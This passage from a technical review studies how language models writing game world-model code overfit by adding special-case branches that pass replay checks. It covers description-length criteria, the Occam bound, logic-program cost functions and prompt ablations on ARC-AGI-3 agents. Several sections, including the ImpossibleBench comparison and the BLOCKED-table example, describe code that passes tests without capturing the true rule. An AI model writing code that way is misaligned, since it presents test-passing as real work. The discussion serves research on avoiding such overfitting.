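Even so, applying these results to dynamics code is an inference. A correct program can't pass the tests in ImpossibleBench, but the true rules of a deterministic game always pass the replay check if the record of each state is complete, so the synthesizer never has to choose between the rules and the tests. It also doesn't break an instruction when it adds a branch for something it can't explain. The situations become similar when the synthesizer can't find the true rule, because a program with a special case may then be the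 only one it can write that passes.

Aguilar Martín's experiments come closer to a direct test, but they don't settle the question. In 20 runs, GPT-5.4 mini wrote the game from the incomplete rules and then repaired its code against a fixed set of sample games. Nine programs reproduced their samples perfectly, none of which included a game decided by the missing tiebreak. In the ten runs whose samples did include one, no program passed. The model may have been unwilling to add exceptions, or it may not have known what to write in them, because the study's error messages originally left out the expected values.

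Aguilar Martín later added the expected values to the messages and ran 12 more attempts with the two models. None of the programs contained the tiebreak, and nine levelled off at about 99.9% accuracy, getting only the tiebreak transitions wrong. But these runs drew new games for every round of repair. A branch for the final position of one game would rarely have helped with the next batch, so a program full of such branches could have scored about the same.

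### When the record is too short

Sometimes the sampled games contain no evidence for the rule. Aguilar Martín proves that if no sampled game triggers a rule, a program with the rule and an otherwise identical program without it make the same predictions. Any score that depends only on those predictions is the same for both, so a preference for the correct program has to come from the specification or from prior knowledge. When each game triggers the rule with probability r, the chance that N independent games all miss it is (1 − r)^N. The tiebreak decided 76 of 3,000 random games, or about 2.5%, so the chance of missing it is 36% with 40 games and 0.6% with 200.

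The same reasoning applies to a rule and a list of exceptions. After five repairs on the 10 by 10 grid, the patch list and the wall rule make different predictions for 55 of the 400 pairs of state and action. A randomly chosen next pair would expose the difference about 14% of the time. Even then, the synthesizer can add a sixth branch, which leaves 54 disagreements.

An agent playing ARC-AGI-3 has little reason to collect the extra evidence needed for a general rule. Walking into a second wall to see whether it also blocks the player uses an action, and RHAE penalizes extra actions. Storing the first wall as an exception and carrying on may take fewer actions, at least until the stored exceptions cause a serious mistake.

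A synthesizer can identify situations where its data don't settle which program is right. Pinductor, presented in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026), compares its candidate programs so far and adds to the repair prompt the situations where they disagree most about the next state. The prompt can't include the correct next state, because the system never observes the true state, but it does point the language model to the gaps in the data.

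Older research on automated program repair measured overfitting on a larger scale. In 2015, *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues) tested two repair tools on buggy programs from an introductory C course. The full collection contained 998 bugs in six small assignments. Each assignment had two separate test sets, one written by the instructor and one generated mainly by software. The tools used the instructor's tests to repair programs, and the researchers used the other set to judge the repairs.

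The median patch from each tool passed every test used for the repair but only 75% of the independent tests. Patches did worse when the tools had fewer tests. If a program had passed most of the tests before the repair, the tools were more likely to break correct behaviour than to fix errors. Removing unnecessary changes from the patches did not reduce the overfitting. The students also overfitted when they fixed their own programs, and neither tool did significantly better than them.

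These tools contained no language model, so training on tests can't explain their overfitting. Repairing code until it passed a fixed set of tests was enough to cause it. But the tools made patches by deleting code and copying pieces from elsewhere in the same program, rather than by writing a new branch for a remembered state, so the 75% figure measures overfitting in general, not how common special cases were.

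### What the language model already knows

If the record fits both a general rule and a list of special cases, the language model's prior knowledge may favour the rule. The clearest successes come from systems that receive the rules in words. Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, had language models write code for three small simulations: a software team's backlog, a shared orchard and a triage queue. The synthesizer was given no transitions, so it had nothing to memorize. Its programs matched the true dynamics in all 24 test runs of 20 steps. They also gave correct answers to every question about states far outside the usual range, where a neural network trained on 10,000 transitions scored 0%.

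Aguilar Martín found something similar with the chess-like game. Once the written rules included the tiebreak, GPT-5.4 mini put it into the code on the first attempt. But clear rules don't guarantee correct code from a weak model. Schwoebel and colleagues' checks accepted every program written by a 3-billion-parameter model, but none of the programs handled all the branches of the rules correctly.

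Translating written rules is easier than inferring them from play. Six and colleagues gave Pinductor ten recorded runs of each task, a description of the task and labels for the parts of the state, but didn't tell it what the actions did. It earned about as much reward as an earlier method that could also see the hidden states. Results improved with stronger language models and got worse when the researchers withheld information about what things meant, so much of the performance came from prior knowledge. Replacing the class names with generic ones made no detectable difference, so the names themselves mattered less.

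WorldCoder also learned a rule that it couldn't have taken from knowledge of ordinary Sokoban. Tang and colleagues added a pair of teleporters that stop working whenever a box blocks them. The agent modelled this behaviour correctly and used the teleporters to solve levels faster. However, the language model's training data probably included teleporters from other games.

Prior knowledge can also lead to the wrong rule. When Aguilar Martín withheld the written rules, two of five programs for a larger version of tic-tac-toe passed the check, and both were correct on the states tested. All five programs for the chess-like game failed, as did all five for Trike, an abstract board game. The model said it didn't reliably know Trike's rules when asked about them directly, but when asked to write the code, it made up definite rules that were wrong. Such a mistake is at least easy to detect, because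 a false general rule makes wrong predictions in many states, and the Trike programs failed on their sample games.

Even without written rules, agents write some general programs for ARC-AGI-3. For example, Twin's program for the tile puzzle ft09 predicted most unseen transitions correctly.

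## Description length and simplicity priors

The patch list and the wall rule both reproduce every recorded step, so the replay check can't distinguish them. A synthesizer needs another criterion to select the rule. One candidate is length, since the patch list grows with the record and the wall rule doesn't.

The more regular a sequence is, the further one can compress it. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* illustrates this with sequences of 10,000 bits. One repeats 0001 throughout, so a one-line loop can print it. Another comes from coin tosses, and the shortest program that prints it almost certainly contains the whole sequence.

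### The two-part criterion

The minimum description length principle (MDL) turns this idea into a method for choosing between explanations. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) traces it to a 1978 paper by Jorma Rissanen. In its simplest form, the method picks the program M that minimizes

L(M) + L(D given M).

L(M) is the number of bits needed to write down the program M, and L(D given M) is the number needed to write down the record D for someone who already has M. For dynamics code, suppose this person also knows the recorded states and actions and needs only the next states. L(D given M) is then the length of the corrections for the steps that the program gets wrong. A lookup table of the recorded steps is a long program that needs no corrections. A program that always predicts "no change" is short but needs many corrections.

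The formula also has a Bayesian reading, because code lengths correspond to probabilities. In a code where no description is the beginning of another, the values of 2^−L over all descriptions add up to at most 1, so they can serve as probabilities. Choosing a code for programs therefore amounts to choosing a simplicity prior, P(M) = 2^−L(M), in which every extra bit halves a program's probability. If the corrections get the same treatment, Bayes' rule gives

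P(M given D) ∝ 2^−(L(M) + L(D given M)).

The program with the shortest total description is then the most probable one given the record.

Using description length to measure simplicity works only if the encoding is chosen before anyone sees the data. Grünwald points out that anyone who has already seen a sequence can design an encoding that describes it as just "1".

*The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in which language models compress data by writing programs, uses the same prior more strictly. A program that prints the wrong output gets probability zero, however short it is. A replay check that requires a perfect score has the same effect on dynamics code. It makes L(D given M) either zero or infinite, so the criterion reduces to picking the shortest program that passes.

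### Counting bits on the grid

The 10 by 10 grid shows the effect of this preference. The description lengths of the rules below are made up for illustration, but those of the table entries and exceptions follow from the size of the grid.

Each entry in the lookup table specifies one of 100 cells, one of four actions and one of 100 outcomes, which takes log₂(100 × 4 × 100) ≈ 15.3 bits. Seven entries therefore take 107 bits and eight take 122. If the complete wall rule takes 120 bits, the table is the shorter program for records of up to seven different transitions, and the rule is shorter for eight or more.

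The patch list is harder for the general rule to beat on description length. Suppose the movement rule takes 80 of the 120 bits and the wall test takes the other 40. An exception that means "blocked here" needs to specify only a cell and an action, which takes log₂(400) ≈ 8.6 bits.

| Blocked moves in the record | Movement rule with exceptions | Movement rule with wall test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.6 bits | 120 bits |
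| 4 | 114.6 bits | 120 bits |
| 5 | 123.2 bits | 120 bits |
| 60 | 598.6 bits | 120 bits |

The wall test makes the program shorter than separate branches for each cell only once there are at least five exceptions. In the 16-step run, the fifth exception is the bump at (9, 4), in the last round of repair. In each of the four earlier rounds, a synthesizer that minimized length would have added a branch for a single cell, just as the careless one did.

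Grünwald writes that MDL methods protect against overfitting automatically. On the grid, that protection takes several bumps to appear. After one bump, the prior makes the patch list about 2.7 billion times as probable as the wall rule. After five, the wall rule is about nine times as probable as the patch list. The criterion favours memorizing when there is little data because a short list of exceptions is shorter than a rule.

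A person would probably suspect a wall after the first bump because of experience with other games. The 40 bits counted for the wall test don't reflect that experience. Because RHAE discourages extra exploration, an agent may see a mechanism only two or three times in a level, and the shortest program may then treat each occurrence as an exception.

### The Occam bound

Preferring short programs reduces the risk of accepting a wrong one, because there are fewer short programs to consider. A program that is wrong in a fraction ε of cases passes n tests drawn independently from the same distribution with probability (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). A single bad program is therefore unlikely to pass a long test, but with enough candidates, some bad program will probably pass by luck.

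To guard against all of them at once, fix a small probability δ of being misled and give each program of length L a share of it, δ × 2^−L. The shares add up to at most δ. Setting e^(−εn) equal to a program's share and solving for ε gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every program that reproduces the whole record satisfies

error ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

Blumer and colleagues published a result of this kind in 1987 under the title *Occam's Razor*.

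For the 120-bit wall rule, with n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is (83.2 + 3.0) / 1,000, or 8.6%. A lookup table that uses 15.3 bits for every transition grows in proportion to n, so its bound is more than 10 at any n. This is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1.

The grid has only 400 state-action pairs, so a table eventually stops growing. The complete table takes 6,115 bits, and its bound falls below 1 after about 4,240 samples. In a game with far more states than an agent can visit, nearly every new state needs a new entry.

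The bound is an upper limit on the error rate, and it can be far too pessimistic. For the patch list with all 60 exceptions, the bound is 42% at n = 1,000, although the list makes no mistakes on its level. The bound is even less informative for real programs. Twin's 305-line program for ft09 predicted 88.9% of new transitions exactly, but with the 74 transitions in its record, the bound falls below 100% only for programs of at most 102 bits, or about 12 characters at eight bits each.

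A better encoding could make the description much shorter. Because code lengths correspond to probabilities, a language model can supply this encoding, with shorter descriptions for programs to which it assigns higher probability. Yoran and colleagues suggest small language models trained on programs as a stronger prior for their own benchmark. The bound holds only if the model's probabilities don't depend on the record, which rules out using the synthesizer's own probability for its program, computed with the counterexamples in the prompt.

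The bound also assumes independent samples, but steps from one run of a game are not independent, because each state follows from the one before and the agent chooses where to go. Even with independent samples, the bound would apply only to the distribution of states the record was drawn from, so a program could satisfy it and still fail throughout the next level.

### Logic programs chosen by length

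Researchers in inductive logic programming have tested length criteria much more directly. A learner in this field receives background facts and positive and negative examples, then searches for logical rules that cover the positive examples but not the negative ones. In some tasks, the learner must infer the rules of a game from records of play, which is close to writing dynamics code.

Special cases are a familiar problem in logic program learning. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) describes overfitted programs as overly large, with extra clauses for particular noisy examples, and uses a minimum description length (MDL) score to counter overfitting.

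Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning MDL Logic Programs From Noisy Data*, built a system called MaxSynth that finds the program with the lowest value of

number of literals + false positives + false negatives.

This score discourages special cases. Each literal, meaning a single condition or conclusion in a rule, adds 1 to the score, and so does each positive example left unexplained. A rule with one condition and one conclusion adds 2, so including it to cover only one example makes the total worse. Hocquette and colleagues prove that an optimal program can't contain a rule with more literals than positive examples covered, and MaxSynth uses this to discard such rules during the search.

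Leaving an observation unexplained, which a strict replay check doesn't allow, is valuable when data are noisy and can be harmful when they are not. Hocquette and colleagues compared MaxSynth with Popper, a related system that looks for the smallest program with no errors on the training examples. These are some of the accuracies on new examples, all from game-playing tasks:

| Task | Mislabelled training examples | MaxSynth | Popper |
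|---|---|---|---|
| iggp-coins | 20% | 100% | 50% |
| iggp-rps | 20% | 100% | 59% |
| iggp-coins | None | 100% | 100% |
| iggp-buttons | None | 80% | 100% |
| iggp-md | None | 75% | 100% |

For iggp-md, MaxSynth chose a program with five literals and two training errors, for a total score of 7. The correct program has 11 literals and no errors, so it scores 11, and MaxSynth prefers the lower score. MaxSynth did not beat Popper on any of the 12 noise-free tasks. ARC-AGI-3 games are mostly deterministic, so a world-model synthesizer that used this score could miss rare but genuine rules in the same way.

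Part of the problem is that the score gives a literal and an error the same weight, which only roughly approximates the number of bits needed to encode each. Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues (2025) calculated the lengths more carefully in *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length*. Minimum message length is an older relative of MDL that always starts from an explicit prior.

Their worked example concerns the numbers 0 to 9. The learner knows which are prime, even or odd, and has seen that a hidden property holds for 2 and 5 but not for 3. The candidate rule is "the property holds for primes". Its message has these parts:

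| Part of the message | Bits |
|---|---|
| Naming the condition "prime", which accounts for 4 of 16 background facts | 2.0 |
| Stating how reliable the rule is | 6.5 |
| Stating how many of the examples the rule covers | 3.6 |
| Picking out the 3 examples from the 4 primes | 2.0 |
| Stating which of the 3 examples are positive | 3.4 |
| Total | 17.5 |

The first row favors general conditions as well as short ones. "Prime" takes log₂(16/4) = 2 bits because it accounts for a quarter of the facts. "Even" accounts for 6 of the 16, so it would take only 1.4 bits. A condition that held for a single number would take 4 bits if it accounted for one fact in 16. On the grid, a prior like this could assign fewer bits to "there is a wall here" than to "this is cell (4, 4)", even if the two conditions had the same number of characters.

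Sharma and colleagues tested the score by generating 10,000 random programs for each task and selecting the best one under each criterion. With a single training example, their score was 6.8 percentage points more accurate than MaxSynth's, averaged over the tasks. Removing the preference for general conditions lowered accuracy by 6.6 points with one example but made no significant difference with more. On the 30 standard tasks, the two scores performed about equally well. A prior that rewards generality therefore seems to help most when there is only one example, which is where plain length does worst.

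Their study also exposed a weakness in MaxSynth's score. When every example is positive, the best program is "everything is true", which is as small as possible and makes no errors. A record of transitions also contains only things that happened, but dynamics code avoids this problem because it has to return exactly one next state, so every recorded outcome rules out all the others.

Hocquette and Cropper (2026) ran the broadest comparison, testing seven cost functions on more than 1,000 tasks in *An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming*. Their version of Popper finds a provably optimal program for each cost function, so weaknesses in the search don't distort the results. No cost function was consistently best. Minimizing errors alone and minimizing MaxSynth's score did best overall, but minimizing MaxSynth's score performed poorly with few positive examples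 because it couldn't find a program that compressed them.

One of the seven cost functions minimizes errors first and program size second, which is nearly the same as choosing the shortest program that passes replay. Hocquette and Cropper found that minimizing size in this way sometimes improved accuracy on new examples and sometimes reduced it. Their tasks come from logic programming, not Python world models, but the results are a reason not to assume that the shortest passing program is correct.

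Evans and colleagues' Apperception Engine, from *Making Sense of Sensory Input* (2021), applies a similar preference to sequences of observations. Hocquette and Cropper list it both with methods that look for the smallest theory with no errors and with methods that balance a theory's size against its errors when data are noisy.

### Weighting many small rules

Another way to control special cases is to let the synthesizer write many small rules and decide how much to trust each one. PoE-World (Piriyakulkij et al., 2025) does this with a world model that is a weighted product of small programs. *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad et al., 2025) develops the approach further with a system called OneLife.

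OneLife learns from a single episode of a survival game with random events, such as zombies wandering towards the player. For each recorded transition, a language model proposes many small laws. Each law has a precondition, which determines when it applies, and an effect, which gives probabilities for one part of the next state. If several laws apply to the same part of the state, OneLife raises each law's probability for an outcome to the power of that law's weight θ, multiplies the results, and rescales the products so that the probabilities of all outcomes add up to 1. It then adjusts the weights to make the recorded transitions as probable as possible.

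A weight of zero turns a law's contribution into a factor of 1, so deleting the law would not change any prediction. Weighting can therefore work as a soft form of pruning.

It removes laws that predict badly, but not laws that predict well by memorizing a case. Suppose a movement law gives 90% to "the player moves to column 5" and 10% to "the player stays in column 4". A second law applies only at (4, 4) and gives the opposite odds. With equal weights, each outcome gets 50%. If the player stayed put, doubling the second law's weight raises the probability of the recorded outcome to 90%. No other prediction changes, because the law doesn't apply anywhere else. The objective that Khan and colleagues optimize has no term for the length or number of laws, so nothing offsets the gain from giving the memorized law more weight. A penalty of a few bits per law would restore the trade-off from the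 grid example.

Khan and colleagues tested how the weights affect predictions by changing only the weighting while keeping the exploration and the proposed laws the same. In the main test, the model had to pick the true next state from a set that included rule-breaking alternatives.

| Weighting method | True next state ranked first | Average number of edits needed to correct a predicted state |
|---|---|---|
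| OneLife | 18.7% | 8.8 |
| No fitted weights | 13.0% | 8.5 |
| PoE-World | 10.8% | 10.6 |

OneLife's weights helped with ranking but not with generating the next state. PoE-World's method did worse than no fitting, but Khan and colleagues had to rebuild it for this game because the original relied on parts written for Atari games. The tests used scripted scenarios that cover the game's mechanics, so they measure performance beyond the training episode, but not how many of the surviving laws were special cases.

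### How the encoding changes the answer

Whether the wall test beats five exceptions depends on how one writes the exceptions down. Three reasonable methods give different answers:

| Method | Bits for five exceptions | Shorter than the 40-bit wall test? |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate branches, each with a cell and an action | 43.2 | No |
| One set of five pairs, in no particular order | 36.3 | Yes |
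| Five corrections that point to steps in the 16-step record | 20.0 | Yes |

The second method needs fewer bits because the order of the branches carries no information. The third leaves the exceptions out of the program and sends them as corrections to the data, at log₂(16) = 4 bits each. It also has the practical advantage of marking the bumps as unexplained rather than presenting them as rules.

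The programming language's vocabulary matters even more. If the language had a built-in wall test that took 5 bits to encode, the rule would be shorter than the exceptions after the first bump. A theorem limits this effect in the long run by showing that, for any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for the same data differ by at most a constant, however long the data are. Grünwald notes that the theorem helps little with small samples, where the choice between hypotheses can depend on arbitrary details of syntax. A difference of 35 bits, which hardly matters for a million transitions, decides the outcome when there are only five.

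A refined version of MDL removes much of this arbitrariness by measuring how many different data patterns a whole family of models can fit. It works for finite lists of well-behaved statistical models, such as polynomials of different degrees, but arbitrary Python programs don't form such a list.

Characters and tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, are the easiest units to count, but both are poor substitutes for bits. In the Python programs for the grid, the branch for (4, 4) adds 55 characters and the wall test adds 77, not counting indentation and line breaks. By this measure, the wall test is already shorter than separate branches at the second bump. But the synthesizer can move its exceptions into a set, where each new one, such as `((4, 5), "right"), `, adds only 19 characters. This makes the program much shorter without changing its behavior. Shortening variable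 names or deleting comments would also lower the count without removing any special cases. Cyclomatic complexity, which counts branches, would also miss exceptions stored in a set.

Compressing the source code before measuring its length doesn't solve the problem. Gzip, a standard compression program, shortens repeated text, so a list of nearly identical branches compresses well. Yoran and colleagues found gzip poorly suited to measuring Python programs, and a simple encoding designed for their own small language worked better.

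### Short rules that are wrong and exceptions that are right

The shortest program can also be a false generalization. On the grid, the false rule that nobody can move right out of column 4 takes log₂(40) = 5.3 bits, because it specifies a column and an action. An exception for a single cell takes 8.6 bits. After the first bump, the program with the false rule is therefore the shortest considered so far, at 85.3 bits, and it remains the shortest until a later move contradicts the rule.

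Similar conditions can be correct, however. After all 16 steps, `x == 9 and action == "right"` can replace the two exceptions at the right border. It is correct for all ten cells there and reduces the total to 111 bits, compared with 120 for the wall rule. So once the language allows conditions on columns, five bumps are no longer enough to make the wall rule the shorter option. The shorter program combines a correct rule for one border with three memorized cells.

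Grünwald answers the objection that the world may not be simple by describing MDL as a strategy. Preferring simple models when data are scarce can be sensible even if the truth is complicated, because a small set of candidates is less likely to contain one that fits by accident. This advice doesn't settle the choice on the grid, though, because the patch list is the simpler model for the first four bumps.

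Grünwald also reports the more serious problem that MDL can fail to find the best candidate if none of them describes the data well. This could happen when none of a synthesizer's candidate programs includes walls, since it would be comparing only different lists of exceptions.

Some exceptions are genuine. A game may have a trapdoor in one particular cell, and a program that predicts it has to specify that cell. The strips of map in Twin's program for bp35 are a larger example. MDL correctly adds to the description length for each exception, but it adds the same amount whether the exception is a real trapdoor or a wall that the synthesizer failed to recognize.

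No calculation on the record alone can always tell these cases apart. Grünwald explains that Rissanen views noise as whatever the current model fails to compress, though a different model might still compress it. In dynamics code, an exception that looks irreducible may turn out to follow from a rule that appears two levels later. Storing a true exception compactly can still matter. In bp35, for example, a map indexed by position would avoid storing overlapping areas twice.

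### Finding the short program

Even with a perfect measure of length, no algorithm can find the shortest program for all data. The length of the shortest program that prints a given sequence is called its Kolmogorov complexity, and mathematicians have proved that no program can compute it for every sequence.

Restricting the language makes an exact search possible. On one game task with 10% noise, MaxSynth's pruning rules reduced the number of programs it considered from 21,025 to 136 and the time from 109 seconds to 2. Unrestricted Python doesn't allow an exact search, but comparing the lengths of finished programs is easy, so a synthesizer could write several repairs that all pass replay and keep the shortest. This would work only if one of the repairs contained the general rule.

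Yoran and colleagues tested how well language models write short programs by giving them sequences of numbers and asking for the shortest Python program that would print each one. Some sequences came from recorded speech, Wikipedia text and human DNA. Others came from small random programs that combined operations such as counting upwards, repeating and reversing, so these often had a short description.

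On the synthetic sequences, GPT-4o wrote a correct program 44.7% of the time and Llama-3.1-405B 33.3% of the time. Correct programs were usually not short. Even after compression with gzip, GPT-4o's averaged 1.65 times the length of the gzipped sequence.

The researchers then read a sample of 25 correct programs for each type of data. On the natural data, more than 95% of these programs just repeated the input in some form, which is equivalent to a lookup table. On the synthetic data, only 20% did. The models could often find a simple pattern when there was one, and otherwise copied the input. Some copying was reasonable, since a short stretch of speech or DNA may have no compact program. But gzip compressed 128-byte pieces of 8-bit audio to 62% of their size, so the audio contained regularities that copying doesn't capture.

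Training on pairs of programs and sequences helped mainly on synthetic tasks. After training on a million pairs, a model with 8 billion parameters solved 92.5% of the synthetic tasks but almost none of the natural ones. Its correct programs for the synthetic tasks averaged 56% of the length of the gzipped sequence. These experiments used models from 2024, so the success rates are weak evidence about current synthesizers. The tasks also differ from world modelling because the program only had to print one fixed sequence, not predict anything new.

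For ARC-AGI-3, Rodionov names MDL as the motivation for keeping world models compact but relies on prompts instead of computing a length.

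## Asking the model to simplify its own code

An agent can ask the language model that wrote its dynamics code to simplify that code, since searching all of Python for the shortest program that passes replay is infeasible. Throughout each game, a script prompted Rodionov's first ARC-AGI-3 agent to replace special cases with shared rules. The agent also used several other mechanisms, so the effect of these prompts couldn't be isolated from its scores. Rodionov tried to separate the effects of the prompts and the other mechanisms in the follow-up study.

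### The schedule and the prompts

The script sends simplification prompts whenever the agent hands back control, which normally happens when it completes a level, loses, or stops without having made a move. Each prompt gets its own turn, in which the agent is supposed to rewrite its code and not play. Early in a game there is one light prompt. Later there are four in a row:

| Prompt | When | What it asks the agent to do |
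|---|---|---|
| Light | Level 1, and the first ten actions of the first attempt at level 2 | Look at the recorded frames again and find a simpler mechanic that makes the special handling unnecessary |
| Pass 1 | From then on | Find places where the model describes what happened too literally, and replace case-by-case behaviour with rules that take parameters |
| Pass 2 | After pass 1 | List every rule, object type and state field that looks too specific, then ask of each one whether the evidence requires it |
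| Pass 3 | After pass 2 | State the goal in one sentence and the mechanics in a few, and drop concepts that exist only because the model grew piece by piece |
| Planner | After pass 3 | Remove level-specific heuristics and branches from the planning code |

In a seven-level game that the agent finishes without losing, this adds 21 turns, one after the first level and four after each of the next five.

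The prompts instruct the agent to assume that the real mechanics are simpler than its current code, test simpler explanations against the recorded observations, and keep its written description of the game consistent with the program.

On the 10 by 10 grid, pass 1 could turn the five branches of the patch list into a wall test. But it also tells the agent to move level-specific facts out of the main logic and into compact data when they are truly necessary. An agent could follow that instruction like this:

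```python
BLOCKED = {1: {((4, 4), "right"), ((4, 5), "right"), ((5, 5), "left"),
               ((9, 5), "right"), ((9, 4), "right")}}
```

The movement function now has one general-looking line that checks `BLOCKED`. The program still passes replay, but it makes the same mistakes as the patch list. In pass 2, the agent is asked whether the model follows the observed trajectories too closely. This gives it another chance to notice the problem, but it has to recognize that the table is a list of memorized cases.

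### The ablation

Rodionov compared four agents, each building on the one before. The textual agent only has to keep a description of the game in words, although it can write throwaway scripts. The executable agent must also maintain a program that models the game and plans in it. The simplification agent adds the prompts above. The verification agent adds templates, a fixed interface for the code, and programs that run the replay check and test the planner.

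The simplification agent therefore has no ready-made replay check. It is prompted to test its simpler hypotheses but has to write the test itself. The verification agent has the check and is instructed to run it after every change to the model, although nothing enforces this.

Each agent played the 25 public games once with each model (GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5) at each level of reasoning effort ("high" and "xhigh"), for a total of 400 playthroughs across 16 combinations of agent, model and effort. The table shows mean RHAE, with the effect of the simplification prompts in the last two columns. Token cost is a token count that weights input tokens less than output tokens.

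| Model and effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification | Simplification minus executable | Token cost relative to executable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 | −2.94 | 1.9× |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 | +8.38 | 1.7× |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 | +7.19 | 2.6× |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 | +3.39 | 2.2× |

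RHAE was higher with the simplification prompts in three of the four settings and lower in the fourth. The number of unsolved levels, out of 183, fell in all four settings, from 92 to 88, 73 to 59, 53 to 34, and 17 to 14.

These differences are small compared with the variation between games. Rodionov's per-game scores imply a standard error of roughly 5 to 7.5 points for each difference, and all four differences are less than twice their standard errors. Averaged over the settings, the gain is 4.0 points with a standard error of about 3.2. The prompts probably help, but one run per game isn't enough to be confident.

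The verification agent ranked first in every setting, beating the simplification agent by 0.62 to 8.56 points while using 1.16 to 1.49 times as many tokens. The replay check may not be the only reason, because the fixed interface and the templates were added at the same time. The verification agent's main prompt also tells it to avoid special cases in other ways, such as by hardcoding as little as possible and never loading recorded observations into the model.

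The executable agent is also prompted to keep its implementation as simple as it can while preserving useful planning. The comparison therefore measures the effect of scheduled rewriting, not the effect of asking for simple code.

Extra thinking time could also explain some of the gain. Higher reasoning effort raised the score of every agent with both models, and the simplification prompts give the agent many more turns to look at old frames. Rodionov didn't test an agent that received the same number of neutral prompts, such as requests to review the game so far. That comparison would help separate the effect of simplifying the code from the effect of extra thinking.

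### The loss with the weakest model

Rodionov had expected that repeated rewriting could harm an agent that doesn't yet have a stable model, especially if it also has to design its own interface. He sees GPT-5.4's result at high effort as an example. The schedule could make this worse, because every lost attempt triggers another round of simplification, so an agent that keeps losing rewrites its code most often.

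The individual games give this explanation less support than the average does. In the weakest setting, the simplification agent scored higher than the executable agent on 15 games, lower on nine and the same on one. The average fell because of a few large drops:

| Game | Executable | Simplification |
|---|---|---|
| m0r0 | 94.68 | 0.00 |
| ft09 | 89.57 | 5.22 |
| ar25 | 100.00 | 36.49 |
| tr87 | 100.00 | 47.30 |

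The drop in m0r0 alone lowered the average by 3.8 points, more than the whole loss. In the other 15 runs of that game, no agent scored below 71. The failed run never got past level 1, so the agent can't have received anything stronger than the light prompt, and the three heavier passes can't have caused the failure. An unlucky run explains it at least as well as a damaged model does.

The verification agent also failed badly on games where it was not generally weak. With GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort, it scored 4.76 on the game r11l, compared with 47.62 to 100 in the other three settings.

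The verification agent received the same simplification prompts as the simplification agent. In the weakest setting it scored 39.16, the highest of the four, so replay checks or a fixed interface might protect a weak model from bad rewrites. But the study did not test an agent with replay checks and no simplification prompts, so the prompts could have raised or lowered that score. Rodionov names the untested agent as one of two missing conditions, along with a textual agent told to simplify its description.

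### A textual model finishes the games

Rodionov later gave GPT-5.6 Sol to updated versions of the textual and verification agents:

| Agent and effort | RHAE | Unsolved levels | Token cost, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual, xhigh | 92.34 | 5 | 32.32 |
| Verification, xhigh | 98.97 | 0 | 90.75 |
| Textual, max | 95.97 | 0 | 30.60 |
| Verification, max | 98.77 | 0 | 103.49 |

At maximum effort, the textual agent completed all 183 levels in 10,111 actions, 41% fewer than the human baseline total of 17,135. It had no persistent world-model program, no simplification prompts and no required replay check. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 after the games became public, so the model may have seen material about them in training. Even so, an agent can evidently play these games well without clean dynamics code.

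The main ablation also scores play rather than programs, so it can't show whether the prompts removed special cases. Rodionov doesn't report the number of special cases, the code's length, or its accuracy on new transitions before and after a pass. A pass could remove 20 special cases from levels the agent has already finished without changing RHAE, or it could leave them all in place and raise RHAE by making the agent notice a visual clue. Rodionov has published the programs from these runs, so someone could compare the number of special cases in the executable and simplification agents' code.

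### Instructions against memorizing

Pinductor, the system that Six and colleagues built for games in which part of the state is hidden, gives its instructions before the language model writes any code. They appear in the prompt under the heading "Generalization principles":

- Base conditions on what a state means and not on the exact arrays in the samples.
- Decide what should happen in every plausible case, including cases the samples don't show.
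- Prefer the shortest rule that fits, since "Long nested branches enumerating specific coordinates almost always overfit."
- Don't refer to episodes or steps, because the program won't have that information when the agent uses it.
- When samples seem to disagree, look for one general rule that covers them all.

The repair prompt repeats these instructions and adds a sixth, which tells the model to keep any case that already worked and add the new one next to it. This protects working code from careless rewrites. But adding cases this way is also roughly how a list of patches grows, so the model has to balance the sixth instruction against the preference for a single rule.

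Six and colleagues never remove the principles from the prompt, so their experiments don't test whether the principles work. Comparing Pinductor with POMDP Coder, the earlier method that has access to hidden states, doesn't test this either, because POMDP Coder's prompts also warn against overfitting to the samples.

In Block, a puzzle about stacking six blocks in three columns, the study compared the generated code with the real game on all 423,360 pairs of state and action. The agent's program was correct on every pair in 63% of the evaluation episodes. In the rest, it was wrong only about what happens when the gripper moves against either end of the row. A program that mostly remembered its 780 recorded steps couldn't have done this, so the agents were using general rules. The principles may have contributed, but the language model might have written the same rules without them.

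A direct test would be cheap, because one attempt to write the Block program costs about one cent and the researchers already have the code to check the result. It would need many attempts, however, because the output varies so much. When the researchers sent the same request 50 times, 18 of the programs matched the real game completely.

### Compressing code without breaking it

Library learning addresses a related problem by finding operations that many programs share and moving them into common functions. LILO, a 2023 system that Rodionov cites as related work, combines this kind of compression with a language model that writes the programs. Most library-learning systems worked on small programs in restricted domains.

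Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, tried it on ordinary Python. Their method, Librarian, takes three related programs at a time and asks a language model for eight different rewrites, each with a shared library. It rejects any rewrite that makes a program pass fewer tests than before. Among the rest, it chooses the one that minimizes

−log p(library) − Σ log p(program given library),

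where the sum covers the rewritten programs and a second language model supplies the probabilities p. This is a description length of the kind discussed in the previous section. If every rewrite fails, Librarian keeps the original code.

The researchers compared it with two coding agents that had to plan and carry out the refactoring themselves. The programs were solutions to programming contests. A description length below 1 means the new code, including the library, is simpler than the original.

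| System | Description length relative to original | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Librarian, with o4-mini | 0.53 | 90.67% |
| Codex, with o4-mini | 0.83 | 74.16% |
| Claude Code, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.07 | 82.50% |
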